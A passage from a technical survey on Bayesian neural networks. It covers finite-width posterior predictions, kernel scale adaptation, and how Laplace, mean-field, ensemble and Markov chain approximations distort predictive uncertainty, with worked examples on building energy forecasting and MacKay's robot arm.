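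Because the draws are exact, the test is not biased by approximate sampling. The 8,596 networks kept at width 1,000 are enough to estimate a posterior mean to within about 1% of the posterior standard deviation. But the experiment covered only a small data set, one architecture and one noise level. The Bayesian prediction also differed clearly from the one given by the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained by gradient descent. The closed form therefore may not describe what ordinary training of a wide network would produce.

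Hron and colleagues show that, apart from the output bias, each weight's posterior approaches its prior as the width grows, though they warn that this result implies little about the weights of any finite network. The function still changes greatly because many tiny changes in the weights add up, which causes trouble for approximations that treat weights separately.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has hidden layers but no nonlinearity, so it computes a linear function of the input whatever its weights are. The coefficients of that function are sums of products of weights, which makes their prior non-Gaussian at finite width.

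With one hidden layer and suitably scaled inputs, the network is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ (uⱼ · x)

where all the weights are standard Gaussians. If we fix the output weights vⱼ, the coefficient vector (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼuⱼ is Gaussian, and each of its components has variance

Q = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ²

The outputs are then jointly Gaussian with covariance QK, where K is the infinite-width covariance matrix with entries x · x′ and Q is a single random factor due to finite width. Since nQ is a sum of n squared standard Gaussians, Q has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/n. Its standard deviation is 0.5 for eight hidden units and about 0.045 for 1,000. Each additional hidden layer multiplies Q by another independent factor of this kind.

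Bassetti and colleagues prove the general version, with any number of layers and outputs. For D outputs, each layer contributes a D × D random matrix instead of a number. With one hidden layer its entries are

Q_ab = (1/n) Σⱼ v_aj v_bj

and it has a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the gamma. The off-diagonal entries link the outputs. In an infinitely wide network, electricity and cooling water would be independent under the prior. In a narrow one they share hidden units, so readings of one also affect the forecast for the other.

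For a single output the predictive distribution is

p(f* | y) = ∫ N(f* | m_Q, s²_Q) p(Q | y) dQ

with

m_Q = Q k*ᵀ(QK + I/β)⁻¹y

s²_Q = Q k(x*, x*) − Q² k*ᵀ(QK + I/β)⁻¹k*

These are the usual Gaussian process formulas with the kernel multiplied by Q. The targets also determine how much weight each value of Q receives:

p(Q | y) ∝ p(Q) · exp(−½[yᵀ(QK + I/β)⁻¹y + log det(I + βQK)])

The exponential is the evidence for scale Q, up to a constant. A linear network with 50 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights, but this integral involves only the product of three random factors.

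Bassetti and colleagues assume that the training inputs and the new input are linearly independent, which requires more input variables than readings. The single-output formula does not need this condition, because f* and y are jointly Gaussian given Q, and QK + I/β always has an inverse.

A linear function whose coefficients have prior variance Q is ordinary linear regression with weight decay, with weight precision α = 1/Q. Averaging over Q in the formula is therefore the same as averaging over an unknown α. MacKay's evidence method learns α from the targets by maximisation, and a finite linear network does something similar by integrating over α, with a prior set by its width and depth.

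### A mixture of two kernel scales

A simple example with two possible scales shows how the targets change the error bars. Suppose Q is either 0.5 or 2, with equal prior probability. There is one training point, the unscaled prior variances are 1, k* = 0.8, and β = 4. As before, outputs are deviations from 500 kilowatts in units of 100 kilowatts.

If Q is 0.5, the latent output has mean 0.53y and variance 0.29. If Q is 2, it has mean 0.71y and variance 0.86. Neither variance depends on y. For a reading of 2, the densities of the reading under the two scales are

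N(2 | 0, 0.75) = 0.032

N(2 | 0, 2.25) = 0.109

so the larger scale has a posterior probability of 0.109/0.141, or 77%. The variance of the mixture is the average of the two variances, 0.732, plus the variance between the two means, 0.022.

| Reading y | Probability of the larger scale | Mean of f* | Variance of f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 77% | 1.34 | 0.75 |
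| 3 | 97% | 2.12 | 0.85 |

A reading of 700 kilowatts gives a forecast of 634 with a standard deviation of 87. A reading of 550 gives 530 with a standard deviation of 72. A Gaussian process with the average scale of 1.25 would have a variance of 0.58 in every row. Surprising readings widen this model's forecast, which they cannot do when the kernel is fixed.

The noise level also affects these probabilities. If β is 1 instead of 4, a reading of 2 raises the probability of the larger scale only to 58%, because noise could more easily have produced the large reading. When a mixture is fitted, β therefore also helps determine which kernel the model uses.

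### A variance-gamma prior

For networks with one hidden layer, the prior over outputs is a variance-gamma distribution, because the variance Q of the Gaussian has a gamma distribution. In a remark on these networks, Bassetti and colleagues incorrectly identify the prior as a multivariate Student's t-distribution, which arises when the precision, rather than the variance, has a gamma distribution.

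The characteristic function, which is the average of exp(itf), settles the matter. For an output with unit prior variance it is

E[exp(−t²Q/2)] = (1 + t²/n)^(−n/2)

As a function of t, this has the shape of a Student's t density, which probably explains the confusion. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) had assigned a Student's t distribution to variables written s̄, the symbol Bassetti and colleagues use for the argument of the characteristic function.

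With two hidden units, the output has a Laplace distribution, and the chance that it lies more than ten standard deviations from zero is about one in 1.4 million. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, the chance is about one in 2,400. The error does not affect the predictive formula, which uses the gamma distribution for Q directly.

### Multiplying β by the width

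In the usual limit, a wide network cannot adapt its kernel to the data. For one hidden layer and large n, the prior density of Q behaves like exp(−(n/2)(Q − log Q − 1)), which peaks more sharply at Q = 1 as n grows. The likelihood of a fixed set of readings does not sharpen with n, so Q converges to 1 whatever the targets and β are.

Theorists can keep the dependence on the data by changing the scaling. In the version that Bassetti and colleagues analyse, one divides the network's output by √n and replaces β by nβ. (They write N for the width, so the new precision appears as Nβ.) The log posterior density of Q is then, to leading order,

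−(n/2)[Q − log Q + yᵀ(QK + I/β)⁻¹y]

The prior and the data now both contribute terms proportional to n. As n grows, Q converges to the value that minimises the bracket, which depends on the targets. With the single training point from the toy example and β = 4, the limit is 1 for y = 0, 1.15 for y = 0.5 and 2.38 for y = 2. The limiting formula in Bassetti and colleagues has a minus sign before the data term, but their mixing weights imply a plus. With a minus, a large target would shrink the kernel.

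This limit helps explain how kernels adapt, but it models predictive uncertainty poorly. The latent variance is s²_Q/n, which vanishes as the network widens. For y = 2, the forecast approaches 645 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts at width 100 and 3 at width 1,000. The assumed noise standard deviation also falls, from 5 kilowatts to 1.6, although the meter is the same. Multiplying β by n is equivalent to tempering the likelihood with T = 1/n, so nβ cannot be the precision of a real instrument at every width.

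Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks. With β = 1, the kernel matrix κ that the posterior favours minimises

I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y

where κ in the second term covers only the training inputs. The cost I(κ) measures how unlikely the kernel is in a random wide network, and it is lowest at the usual infinite-width kernel. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the favoured kernel differs from that one unless all the targets are zero. In a nonlinear network the kernel can change its shape as well as its scale, so some inputs can become more similar to each other and others less. Their numerical experiments concentrate on networks with one hidden layer.

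### When there are as many readings as hidden units

A finite network can also adapt its kernel with β fixed, if there are enough readings. The evidence for Q is a product of contributions from N readings, and the sharpness of the prior on Q depends on n, so the adaptation depends on the ratio N/n.

For a linear network with one hidden layer and exact readings, the single-output formula gives a simple equation for the most probable scale when N and n are both large:

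nQ² + (N − n)Q − rN = 0, with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/N

The quantity r is the average squared size of the targets after allowing for their prior variances and correlations, so it should be close to 1 if the infinite-width prior is right. If r = 4, the targets are twice as large as they would typically be under that prior. The scale is then 1.23 with ten hidden units per reading, 2 with one, and 3.26 with ten readings per hidden unit, so it gets closer to 4 as the network gets narrower.

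With exact readings, the predictive mean k*ᵀK⁻¹y does not depend on Q, and the latent variance is proportional to Q. Finite width therefore changes only the error bars, narrowing them when r is below 1 and widening them when r is above 1. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which finite networks with about ten hidden units per reading beat the infinite-width prediction only when yᵀK⁻¹y was below the number of readings, which in that task meant fewer than three layers. The change in the error bars may explain this result. If the error is an average over networks drawn from the posterior, as is common in this literature, a narrower posterior around the same mean lowers it. Predictions that use only the posterior mean would not improve.

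### What changes with nonlinear units

A linear network's forecast is a linear function of its inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth. With one output, the data can change only the overall scale of the kernel, so the network can't learn, for example, that two very different temperatures lead to similar loads. Exact results for linear networks therefore show that finite width makes the error bars depend on the targets, but they don't show how a nonlinear network learns useful features.

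Hanin and Zlokapa took a small step away from linearity. Each of their L layers applies the function t + ψt³/(3L), which is nearly linear, but the effects of many layers add up. With exact readings and typical inputs, they found that the infinite-width formula holds only if

LN/n

is close to zero. Depth and the number of readings both push the network away from the Gaussian limit. Three layers of 1,000 units with 100 readings give a ratio of 0.3, whereas one layer of eight units with MacKay's 2,926 readings gives about 366.

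To first order in this ratio, and for suitably structured data, the correction shifts the predictive mean as if the kernel weighted inputs differently according to how they line up with the main directions of variation in the data. A change of scale could not do this in a linear network with exact readings. The derivation is at a physicist's level of rigour and requires fewer readings than input variables, so it does not apply to the building.

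In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) treat strongly nonlinear networks by assuming that their kernels fluctuate as in a linear network. Under the prior, the kernel is then the nonlinear infinite-width kernel multiplied by one random gamma-distributed factor per layer. They compared this approximation with samples from the posteriors of networks with 200 units per layer, trained on handwritten digit images with β = 10. The predicted and sampled errors agreed closely, with R² values of 0.993 for training error and 0.999 for test error.

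In the experiments, the approximation worked for up to about ten layers and about a thousand training examples, although it developed systematic errors when both numbers were large. Its accuracy is surprising because it uses only a few random factors, while the true kernel can change in many other ways. However, the scores measure average squared error, so they do not show whether the approximation gets the full predictive distribution right at each input.

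*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also obtains an exact predictive distribution for a nonlinear network, by limiting the inner weights to a finite list of candidates. Each candidate fixes the hidden units, so inferring the output weights is ordinary Bayesian linear regression. The predictive distribution is then a mixture with one component per candidate, weighted by the evidence for that candidate. One component dominates only if its candidate's evidence far exceeds the others'.

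For networks that are wide but not infinite, Lu calculated the leading correction to the mean as well as to the variance. In the cosine network discussed earlier, let the prior variance be 1, the noise variance σ² and the covariance between the two outputs c, and define a = 1/√(1 + σ²). The correction to the mean is approximately

cσ²a⁵(a³y³ − 3ay)/(4n)

and it vanishes when the readings are exact. Lu gives it a minus sign, but carrying out the derivation gives a plus. The plus also makes sense in terms of the mixture, because a large reading favours large kernels, which follow the readings more closely. With 25 hidden units, c = 0.8, σ² = 0.25 and y = 3, the correction is about 0.013 on a mean of 1.92. The mean is much less sensitive to width here than the variance, which changed by 13% in the earlier example with the same number of units.

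Whether finite width improves predictions depends on how well the infinite-width kernel suits the data. Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width* by drawing 200 functions for each setting from Gaussian processes with known kernels. They used a Markov chain sampler to fit the posterior of networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units, then compared the networks' errors and log-likelihoods on new data with those of the infinite-width limit.

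Finite networks mostly predicted better than the infinite-width limit when the limit's kernel differed from the one that generated the data. Their advantage grew with the mismatch and shrank as the width increased. If the kernels match exactly, the infinite-width limit is the true model, so no other method can have a better expected log-likelihood.

Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the heavier tails of the finite-width prior, which allow large contributions from waves of many frequencies. Removing the high frequencies from the prior made the finite networks' predictions worse, which supports this explanation. But the infinite-width model used the same fixed prior variances as the network it was compared with. A finite network learns the scale of its kernel, among other things, so choosing the infinite-width model's variances by maximising the evidence might have closed some of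 the gap with much less computation.

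## How approximate posteriors change the predicted uncertainty

For an ordinary nonlinear network, the average over the posterior has no closed form. Computing it on a grid is infeasible, because ten values for each of 100 weights give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The posterior also often has several separate peaks, as *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* notes. Practical methods therefore replace the exact posterior with samples from it or with a simpler distribution, which can make the error bars too wide or too narrow.

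### Averaging over posterior draws

Suppose we have J weight vectors w₁, …, w_J drawn from the posterior, and let fⱼ be the output of network j at the new input. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the usual estimates, which for constant noise are

mean of y* ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ fⱼ

variance of y* ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ (fⱼ − mean)² + 1/β

The first term estimates the variance of the latent output. If four draws predict 600, 620, 640 and 660 kilowatts, their mean is 630 and their variance is 500. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts adds 400 to the variance, so the standard deviation of a new reading is 30 kilowatts. Dividing by J, the number of draws, underestimates the variance of the latent output on average, and the error is larger when there are few draws. Dividing by J − 1 corrects this and raises the standard deviation of a new reading to about 33 kilowatts.

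A hundred independent posterior draws are enough to estimate the mean to within about a tenth of the latent standard deviation, and that standard deviation to within about 7%. These figures don't depend on the number of weights, but the draws are hard to obtain.

### Markov chain sampling

A Markov chain sampler moves through the space of weights in random steps, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Researchers often use one such sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as the reference method. It generates its steps by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is −log p(w | y).

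1. Draw a random momentum r for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the motion in small steps. Each step changes the momentum by half a step along the downhill gradient, moves the weights by a full step along the momentum, and then changes the momentum by another half step.
3. Compute the total energy H = −log p(w | y) + ½‖r‖² at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability exp(H_start − H_end), or with certainty if the energy fell. Otherwise count the old weights again.

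For a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, the height is w²/2 and its slope is w. Suppose the sampler starts at w = 1 with momentum r = 0.5 and uses a step size of 0.5. The momentum first falls to 0.25, the weight moves to 1.125, and the momentum then falls again to −0.031. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the sampler accepts the move with a probability of 99%. Exact motion would conserve the energy, and the third stage corrects for the error from taking finite steps.

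The method needs no integral because the unknown evidence p(y) cancels in the energy difference. But every small step requires the gradient over all the training data, so a thousand draws with 50 steps each would take 50,000 passes through the data. Successive draws are also correlated, so a thousand of them may be only as informative as far fewer independent draws. If a chain never crosses from one peak of the posterior to another, nothing in its draws shows that it missed a peak.

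### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation starts from the most probable weights ŵ, which ordinary training with weight decay provides. It replaces the log posterior near ŵ by a quadratic, which makes the posterior a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance

Σ = (matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | y) at ŵ)⁻¹

A common version also treats the network's output as linear in the weights near ŵ. The latent output then has mean f(x*; ŵ) and variance gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of f(x*; w) with respect to the weights at ŵ.

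Both steps are exact for a linear model but only approximate for the one-weight network with output eʷx, used earlier for Wolpert's objection. Let the prior for w be a standard Gaussian, β = 4, and the single reading at x = 1 be 2, which stands for 700 kilowatts. The most probable weight is 0.65, where the output is 1.92 and the second derivative of the negative log posterior is 15.0. The output has slope 1.92 in w, so its approximate standard deviation is 1.92/√15.0 = 0.49. Numerical integration over the exact posterior gives a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.51. In kilowatts, the approximate forecast is 692 ± 49 and the exact one is 678 ± 51. The approximate standard deviation is nearly right in this example, but the mean is too high by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

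A larger risk is that the Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior. The prediction then leaves out real uncertainty if a missed peak represents a different function, rather than the same function with two hidden units swapped. The size of Σ is also a practical obstacle. For a network with a million weights, Σ has 10¹² entries, so many programs apply the method only to the last layer.

### An independent Gaussian for each weight

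Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own Gaussian, with mean mₐ and variance sₐ², independent of all the others. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this doubles the number of quantities to train. Training minimises

KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(y | w)]

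The second term is the expected misfit, which a program estimates by drawing weights from q. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior. With a prior of precision α it equals

½ Σₐ [α(mₐ² + sₐ²) − 1 − log(αsₐ²)]

Minimising the whole expression is equivalent to minimising KL(q ‖ posterior).

If the posterior is Gaussian, the answer is simple. Let Λ be the posterior precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance Σ. The optimal means are the exact posterior means. The part of the objective that involves sₐ² is ½(Λₐₐsₐ² − log sₐ²), and setting its derivative to zero gives

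sₐ² = 1/Λₐₐ

This is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known. It cannot exceed the weight's true posterior variance, which is why mean-field methods are often called overconfident.

### Ensembles with random anchors

An ensemble trains several networks and treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. If each member has ordinary weight decay, this can fail badly. In a linear model the penalised loss has a single minimum, so all the members are identical and the spread is zero. Pearce and colleagues proposed pulling each member towards its own random target instead. Member j draws an anchor aⱼ from the prior and minimises

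(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + (α/(βN)) ‖w − aⱼ‖²

For a linear model with prior covariance I/α, the ensemble members' weights have the exact posterior mean, but their covariance is αΣ² instead of the exact posterior covariance Σ. The two covariances agree in directions the data do not constrain, where both equal I/α. The ensemble is too narrow in the directions the data do constrain, because the anchors vary between members but the noise in the targets does not. Earlier work, which Pearce and colleagues discuss, also adds fresh simulated noise to each member's targets. In linear regression this gives exact posterior draws, for the same reason that the pathwise method does for Gaussian processes.

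Pearce and colleagues argue that real networks come close to two cases in which anchoring alone is exact. Some weights have no effect on the training outputs, such as the outgoing weights of a hidden unit that is inactive over the whole training range. Others are almost perfectly correlated, so a change in one cancels a change in another. On Boston house-price data, they compared anchored ensembles with the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks. The difference shrank as they added members and widened the networks, but some of it remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

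Their benchmark results are also mixed. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.96 for the ensemble and 0.86 for the Gaussian process on a building-energy data set, and 0.37 and 0.49 respectively on a yacht data set. Although the two methods are supposed to agree, the gap was large on a low-noise naval data set, where the ensemble scored −7.17 and the Gaussian process −10.05.

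### One reading, two directions

A model with two weights makes the differences visible. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and β = 4, and take one reading at x = (1, 1). In the building, x₁ and x₂ might be temperature and sunshine, which tend to rise together. The posterior precision matrix is

Λ = I + 4·(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1), with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5)

The posterior precision matrix has eigenvalue 9 along the diagonal where both inputs rise together and 1 along the diagonal where one rises and the other falls. The exact posterior variances in these directions are therefore 1/9 = 0.11 and 1. The mean-field approximation treats the two weights as independent and gives each a variance of 1/5 = 0.2, so its variance is 0.2 in every direction. This is 1.8 times the exact variance along the first diagonal and one fifth of the exact variance along the second.

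The table gives the standard deviation, in kilowatts, of the latent output and, in brackets, of a new reading. As before, outputs are in units of 100 kilowatts.

| Method | At (1, 1), like the data | At (1, −1), unlike the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, and Laplace | 47 (69) | 141 (150) |
| Mean-field | 63 (81) | 63 (81) |
| Anchored ensemble | 16 (52) | 141 (150) |
| Ensemble with ordinary weight decay | 0 (50) | 0 (50) |

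The mean-field forecast would have the same error bars on a hot overcast day, which the data don't cover, as on a hot sunny one. The anchored ensemble has the opposite problem, with error bars that are correct away from the data but too narrow close to them. The forecast for a reading also includes noise, which hides part of both errors.

### Mean-field error bars on familiar data

Odgers and colleagues, in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression. Averaged over the training inputs, the exact variance of the latent output is

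(k − α · tr Σ)/(Nβ)

where tr Σ is the sum of the weights' posterior variances. The numerator is MacKay's γ, the effective number of parameters. The mean-field average has the same form, with the sum of the mean-field variances in place of tr Σ. Each of those is at most the true variance, so less is subtracted and the average is larger. Understating the variance of every weight therefore causes the overstatement for predictions. In the example, γ is 0.89 and its mean-field counterpart is 1.6. Odgers and colleagues assume one prior variance for all weights, but the same steps work if each weight has its own.

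They also show that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1. In the example above, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. So if the mean-field variance is too small in some directions, it must be too large in others, and if it is slightly too small in many directions, it can be much too large in the few that remain.

The mean-field error along the data grows as weights are added to the example, if the data still constrain only one direction and the total precision in that direction stays at 9. With k weights, the mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 8/k). This is 0.2 for two weights and 0.99 for 1,024, which is almost the prior variance, though the exact variance along the data is still 0.11. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance returns to the prior variance as k grows. Their proof requires the precision contributed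 by the data to stay fixed, but in their written set-up, every component of the input keeps its size as weights are added. The precision from the data therefore grows with k, and the mean-field variance would stay below the prior variance.

In experiments with 2 and with 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, cooling the approximate posterior improved the log-likelihood on new data from the training direction, and the improvement was much larger with 1,024 weights. In that larger model, the uncooled mean-field forecast did far worse on these data than the forecast from the single most probable weight vector, which includes no uncertainty about the function. On data at right angles to the training direction, the best temperature was above 1 for 2 weights and about 1 for 1,024. No single temperature can work everywhere in the two-weight example, because matching the exact variance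 requires T = 0.56 along the training direction and T = 5 at right angles to it.

A curve-fitting test gave similar results. The model fitted sin(x)/x with 16 and then 1,024 bell-shaped basis functions, and only their weights were inferred. The exact predictions hardly changed, but the mean-field intervals went from close to the exact ones with 16 functions to far too wide with 1,024.

The experiments on real data used several standard regression data sets, with 500 basis functions and 15 random splits. The noise level, prior precision and length-scale were chosen by maximising the evidence, and one end of an input's range was held out as unfamiliar data. A search over 100 temperatures then found the one that brought the mean-field predictive distribution closest to the exact one. On the training data and similar test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every data set and every measure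 of closeness. On the unfamiliar data it was always higher, and often above 1. These experiments compare two predictive distributions from the same model, so they isolate the approximation error but do not show whether the model's intervals contain the right share of real targets.

### Wide networks that return to the prior

In linear regression, the mean-field method gets the mean right. In a neural network it can get the mean wrong too, because the network multiplies weights from successive layers. A simple example is a linear network with one input, one hidden layer of M units, and slope Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, work out the posterior when the data fix this slope. Every weight has mean zero, because flipping the signs of uⱼ and vⱼ together changes nothing. The whole slope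 therefore comes from the covariances between uⱼ and vⱼ, which the mean-field method sets to zero. Each pair's covariance is the slope divided by M, or 0.002 for a slope of 2 and 1,000 units. These covariances are individually negligible, but they add up to the slope, which is all the network has learned from the data.

A mean-field approximation sets all these covariances to zero. It can produce a slope only by giving some weights nonzero means, which moves q away from the prior and adds to the KL term.

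Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculate when this is worth the cost. Their network is linear with d inputs and M hidden units, and its prior keeps the output variance independent of M. They assume uncorrelated inputs with a mean square of 1. Let b be the vector of least-squares coefficients. If the mean weights produce coefficients of length ℓ, the KL term rises by at least √(dM)·ℓ, and the expected misfit falls by at most Nβ‖b‖·ℓ. If

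M > (Nβ)²‖b‖²/d

the cost always exceeds the gain, and every mean is exactly zero. As M grows with the data fixed, the variances also return to their prior values, and the forecast becomes the prior forecast. The exact posterior of the same network converges to the infinite-width Gaussian process posterior, which does use the data.

With d = 2 and ‖b‖ = 2, the threshold is eight hidden units when Nβ = 2 and eight million when Nβ = 2,000. The collapse is therefore a danger mainly for networks that are wide compared with the information in their data. Below the threshold the approximation is still odd, because at most one hidden unit has nonzero means at the optimum.

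### Lowering the temperature as the width grows

A natural remedy is to give the data more weight. Tempering the likelihood with T below 1 multiplies the KL term by T. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how fast T must fall with the width, using schedules

T = τ/Mᶜ

where τ and c are positive constants. The mean and the variance respond at different rates.

For the mean, the penalty is now at least T√(dM)·ℓ, and the largest possible gain is still Nβ‖b‖·ℓ. The two are of the same order when T is proportional to 1/√M, which corresponds to c = 1/2. If T falls more slowly, the mean stays at zero, and if it falls faster, the penalty becomes negligible and the mean goes to the least-squares prediction. At c = 1/2, the mean is the least-squares prediction multiplied by 1 − τ/τ* when τ is below τ* = Nβ‖b‖/√d, and zero otherwise.

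All M hidden units contribute to the variance. Each unit's output weight has a variance of about 1/M, so the tempered likelihood adds a precision of only about Nβ/(TM) to that unit's input weights, whose prior precision is d. This added precision vanishes as M grows unless T falls at least as fast as 1/M (c = 1). If T falls faster than 1/M, the variance goes to zero.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa simulated 40 readings with d = 2 and a noise variance of 20. The table gives the limits at one new input, with τ chosen to match the exact value where possible.

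| Schedule | Mean of f* | Variance of f* |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c = 1/2, τ = τ*/2 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| c = 1, τ = 2.62 | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| c above 1 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Exact infinite-width posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |

No other row matches the exact values in the last row. A temperature low enough to bring the variance below its prior value also moves the mean past the exact value to the least-squares one. Harvey and colleagues proposed multiplying the likelihood by the ratio of weights to readings, which corresponds to c = 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa find that this scaling gives the least-squares mean in this network and, with 40 readings and two inputs, a variance above the exact one.

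The computed optima confirm the theory, but sometimes only at very large widths. The computations went up to 2²⁸ hidden units, about 268 million. For c = 0.95, the variance fell to 0.29 at about 1,000 units, close to the exact value of 0.25, then rose to 0.36 at the largest width, well short of its limit of 0.50. A schedule that fails in the limit can therefore be reasonable at a practical width. The theorem describes the best possible q, and it is an open question whether gradient training finds it in a very wide network. Zhang and Randrianarisoa did not study cold posteriors.

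### Evidence from nonlinear networks

The results of Odgers and colleagues hold for models that are linear in their weights, and the thresholds at c = 1/2 and c = 1 apply to linear networks with one hidden layer. The collapse also occurs in some nonlinear networks. According to Zhang and Randrianarisoa, Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that the mean-field predictive distribution returns to the prior in wide networks whose activation function is odd and has a bounded slope. Tanh meets both conditions, but the widely used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, does not.

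Direct tests on nonlinear networks are small. Odgers and colleagues trained two mean-field networks, each with two layers, on a sine curve. The network with 512 units per layer had clearly wider intervals over the training data than the one with 16, as the linear theory suggests, but the researchers had no exact posterior for comparison. Pearce and colleagues showed the opposite error, too little uncertainty, by comparing mean-field networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Gaussian processes. In their one-dimensional example, the mean-field networks failed to reproduce the extra uncertainty in the gap between groups of data points.

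Kobialka and colleagues ran much longer chains. They collected ten million draws from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, trained on measurements of aerofoil noise. Individual weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, but the weights were correlated in complicated ways. This agrees with the linear case, where the data affect the posterior largely through correlations that a mean-field method discards. The log-likelihood on test data improved quickly over the first 10 to 20 chains and slowly after that, so useful predictions may not require exploring the whole posterior.

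They also compared four methods on standard regression datasets, using networks of about 700 weights and three train–test splits. These are the results for two of the datasets. Higher log-likelihood and lower error are better.

| Method | Aerofoil: log-likelihood | Aerofoil: error | Energy: log-likelihood | Energy: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (last layer) | −1.06 | 0.237 | −1.05 | 0.065 |
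| Mean-field | −0.98 | 0.276 | −0.95 | 0.126 |
| Ensemble of 10 | −0.29 | 0.269 | 1.56 | 0.050 |
| Markov chain sampling | 0.02 | 0.184 | 1.95 | 0.041 |

Laplace and mean-field have much lower log-likelihoods, probably mostly because their predicted spread is too large, perhaps from the noise setting. Their log-likelihoods are close to −1 on all four sets even though the errors differ greatly, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1 would score roughly that on any of them. On the energy data, a Gaussian as wide as the Laplace method's actual error of 0.065 would score about 1.3. The low log-likelihoods are therefore probably weak evidence about the shape of the posterior. The errors of the mean forecast are safer evidence. Sampling had the lowest error on three of the four sets, and Laplace had the lowest on the fourth, the bicycle rental data.

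A comparison at equal computing time avoids much of this problem, because the ensemble and the sampler used the same kind of network. On the aerofoil data, running one chain took about 12 times as long as training one network, so Kobialka and colleagues compared ten chains with an ensemble of 125 networks. The chains had a log-likelihood of 0.77 and an error of 0.14, compared with 0.03 and 0.29 for the ensemble.

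*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks (2025)* reached the opposite conclusion about variational methods. In its experiments, they gave better uncertainty estimates overall than Markov chain sampling, and combining several variational fits matched the sampler's accuracy with much less computation. Both findings can be right. The guarantee for Markov chains applies to infinitely long runs, and the 2025 paper stresses that samplers cannot fully explore a posterior with many peaks. A sampler that misses some peaks also only approximates the posterior, and its errors depend on where the chains start and how long they run. Better predictions also do not prove a closer match to the exact posterior, since a wrong posterior can compensate for a wrong prior or noise level.

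The choice of method matters more when new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* compared a Gaussian process, a mean-field network and two other methods on a known one-dimensional curve. Within the training range, the prediction intervals of all four methods contained close to the stated share of new measurements. When the test also included inputs outside that range, none of the four methods achieved this, and their intervals differed visibly.

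## Simulations in which the true noise is known

Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain only 70% of new meter readings. The assumed noise may be too small, the prior may favour functions that are too smooth, or the approximate posterior may have missed a peak. We can rarely tell these causes apart using real readings, but we can in a simulation. Setting β to its true value rules out a wrong noise level, drawing the function from the model's own prior rules out a wrong prior, and using a model with an exact posterior rules out approximation error. Introducing these errors one at a time then shows how each affects the predictions.

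### MacKay's robot arm

MacKay's 1992 paper on backpropagation networks contains an early experiment of this kind. A robot arm has two joints, and the network learns to predict the position of the hand from the two joint angles:

y₁ = 2.0 cos x₁ + 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = 2.0 sin x₁ + 1.3 sin(x₁ + x₂)

MacKay added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates, so the true β was 400. He fixed β at this value and let only the weight precision α adapt, so the experiment did not test whether the evidence could recover β. It did allow a check on γ, the effective number of parameters, because at the true β the training misfit βS should equal N − γ. This was roughly so in the larger networks, but the misfit was higher in networks with too few hidden units to represent the arm's motion.

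At first the evidence was a poor guide to test error, because some networks that predicted new positions well had low evidence. The typical size of their weights differed between the two layers, so a prior with a single α for all weights suited them badly. MacKay then used separate values of α for the weights into the hidden units, the hidden units' biases, and the output weights. After that, networks with higher evidence mostly had lower test error. A wrong noise level could not have caused the original mismatch, since β was correct throughout. But the test errors had prompted the change of prior, as Wolpert complained, so the better agreement was not an independent test of the evidence.

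### One curve, three assumed noise levels

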